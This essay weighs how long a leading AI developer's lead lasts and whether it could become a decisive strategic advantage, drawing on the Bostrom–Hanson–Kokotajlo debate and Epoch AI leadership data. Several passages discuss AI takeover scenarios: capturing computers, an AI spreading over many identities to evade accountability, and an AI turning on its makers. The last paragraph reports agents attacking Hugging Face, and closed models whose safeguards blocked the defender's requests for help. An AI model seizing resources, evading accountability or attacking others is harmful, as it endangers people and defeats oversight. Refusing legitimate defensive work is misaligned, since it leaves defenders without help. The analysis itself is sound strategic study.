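Whoever finds an optimisation relies on secrecy to keep the lead, and may not notice a leak, because they still have the idea after others copy it. Captured computers are harder to hide because their owners lose the use of them. The captor doesn't have to worry about imitators but does risk retaliation, since an owner who finds an intruder can cut the power within minutes. If nobody can cut the power, rivals have to rebuild their computing capacity, which is slow. A rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's capacity and triples its own every year needs about two years to catch up, even if the leader stops growing.

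A lawful lead can provoke retaliation too. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano thought others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it steal theirs. A reader replied that an AI could avoid being held accountable by spreading itself over many identities, and could break up cooperation among its opponents.

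Rivals can also imitate a model without learning how it works. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, so a company that sells access to its best model also supplies the material for copying it. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on open models, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation in July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which greatly narrowed the gap with the best closed models. The White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. It is therefore difficult to punish imitators when the leader's own industry benefits from the copies.

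### Bostrom's front-runner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether a single project could come to dictate the future. As Grace summarises his argument, a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it was far enough ahead of the next one, and the speed of the takeoff would largely determine the gap. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff lasting days would end before a rival several months behind had begun its own.

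A slower takeoff could have the same result if it accelerated. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows without limit as the takeoff approaches 18 months. A rival on the same path but 10.4 months behind would only have doubled its intelligence by the time the leader's had increased a thousandfold, so the leader would be 500 times as intelligent.

Bostrom also argued that a rival that watched the leader closely might still need months to change its approach. One reader asked why the rival couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method would not win, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware. For a language model, the rival would also need the trained weights, or enough computing power to train its own.

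One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a historical example of such an advantage, since a few hundred men twice defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that an AI could find human allies too. Another example was the United States in 1945, which might have used its monopoly on nuclear weapons to dominate the world. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found world domination much harder.

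### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in 2014 that Bostrom had assumed the crucial step. He doubted that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. If it shared nothing, it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Others can also use AI to improve AI, sell their improvements to one another, and spend the proceeds on research. A project that keeps everything secret loses this income.

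Hanson argued that ability comes from many modest innovations, so a project would have to improve thousands of software modules to get ahead in every area. He compared one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" by himself. He allowed that brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, might bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. He accepted this missing-part argument for emulations but not for AI software in general.

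In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, equivalent to a $10 trillion effort, to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that a project could aim at something smaller than the whole economy, such as the armed forces of the major powers. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

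Hanson's objection is much weaker against a leading AI company of 2026 than against a small team, if effective compute is what matters. OpenAI has about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its rivals together have about eight times as much as it does. A secret optimisation that made its compute eight times as effective would therefore give it as much effective compute as all of them combined. The objection still holds if the company also needs factories, armies or knowledge that only experiments can provide.

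### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a leader would not need a jump. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that on several occasions since industrialisation, a great power could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead.

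He also answered Hanson's objection. A secretive project can still use what everyone else publishes, so it doesn't have to out-innovate the world to stay ahead. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader finds 50 and its closest rival 40, and both keep theirs secret. After two years, the leader has access to 2,100 ideas and the rival to 2,080. The leader is still ahead, although it finds only about a twentieth as many ideas as everyone else combined.

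Kokotajlo expected secrets to last long enough because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain had failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one company. Even in a soft takeoff, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

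*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later withdrew the original post's central argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the leader is 20 ideas ahead after two years, but its rival gains 1,040 ideas a year and can find another 20 in a week. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, a 20-idea lead amounts to less than a day.

Kokotajlo explained the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of projects that each rely entirely on their own research. Public research acts like a strong wind that supplies 90 per cent of both cars' acceleration, which greatly shrinks the gap in time. For a leader that depends on public research, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would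 be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

One reader asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on ideas would probably be better. Even so, the initial lead would be too small. He had assumed that the leader would need the equivalent of 30 years of industrial progress, and a lead of a few months at the start is worth far fewer ideas than that. The leader would have to make up most of the difference through its own secret research. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff could probably do this.

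A crucial optimisation could supply many ideas' worth of progress at once, which would avoid part of this difficulty. The lead would still be worth less time if the whole field then sped up. It also matters who holds the optimisation. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that gained control of the US government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, not one that went to war with it.

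### A lower bar than domination

A party may not need a decisive advantage to do enormous harm. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for any set of advantages, technological or otherwise, large enough to threaten humanity with catastrophe. Sotala's example was an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over the world. He also pointed out that an AI might turn against its makers only to gain more freedom of action or to protect itself from stronger AIs.

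A major advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe, doesn't have to last as long as one that lets a party dominate everyone else. Domination requires staying ahead for as long as others could resist, while a catastrophe requires a lead only for the duration of the attack, because a rival that catches up a month later can't undo the damage. Even a rival with equal abilities may be able to retaliate but not defend itself. Evidence that leads are short therefore counts strongly against lasting domination but only weakly against catastrophe.

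### How quickly rivals have caught up

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

The seven-week figure understates how long a developer can stay ahead. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, although each score had a confidence interval more than ten points wide. A new leader may also come from the same company as the previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days.

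Those were among the first reasoning models, so they offer a rare example of how long rivals take to copy what was probably a crucial optimisation. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, and R1 scored higher on the index than o1-preview had. By then OpenAI had improved on the method with o1 and was still ahead.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how long it takes for an ability to become available to almost everybody. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points. At a rate of 14 or 15 points a year, that is between six and seven months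 of progress, so six months is probably the better estimate of the lag.

The lag varies a good deal between developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

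### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the field is moving. One common measure of ability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles at a steady rate, then

factor = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a four-month lead is a factor of two. When the follower can complete four-hour tasks, the leader can complete eight-hour ones. This is a valuable commercial advantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between the Spanish and the Aztecs. The table shows how the factor changes with the length of the lead and the doubling time.

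| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If progress speeds up until the length of task that AI can do unaided doubles every month, a four-month lead becomes a factor of 16. When the follower's AI can do a day's work, the leader's can do more than three working weeks' worth. This assumes that followers still take four months to catch up. If they also become four times as fast, the lag falls to one month and the factor is two again. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, and the size of the lead depends on whether imitation speeds up as much as the rest of progress.

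Imitation by rivals may only partly keep pace. AI could help them work out what the leader had done, but they would still need to obtain chips and complete a training run. The record so far is ambiguous. Leading models now lose their place much faster than GPT-4 did, but the average lag of open models, which Epoch AI put at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, was slightly longer in 2026. That difference is too small to establish a trend.

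If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a sudden tenfold jump equals about 13 months of progress. If rivals can copy the method in four months, the lead lasts only four months. If they can't copy it, they still catch up in about 13 months through ordinary progress, unless the leader keeps improving too. A jump gives a much longer lead only if it is hard both to copy and to match by other means.

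### Leads that the public can't see

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer withholds a model for four months and its rivals are four months behind its public models, the true lead is eight months, or a factor of four at the four-month doubling time. Rivals may be withholding models too, so public scores can also exaggerate a lead.

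Claude Mythos Preview is an example from 2026. Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partners in its Project Glasswing programme had been using it before the public could. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI tools may have contributed, but a few months of private access seem to have had a large practical effect. The partners used the model to fix flaws that an attacker with the same head start could have exploited.

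Epoch AI's data from May also list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, without an index score. Companies that publish their models' weights have been taking longer to do so. According to @IT, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published those of Behemoth.

A private lead could grow if the withheld model sped up its owner's research, though this would be a step towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. This suggests that the agents are worth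 about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in computing power, which would help a leader but not let it get far ahead of everyone else within weeks. These guesses are a rough measure, however, and the value of the agents is rising quickly.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely in one skill. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking, the skill most useful for capturing computers. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones.

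A defender may not even be able to use the best model on sale. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, but @IT reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.
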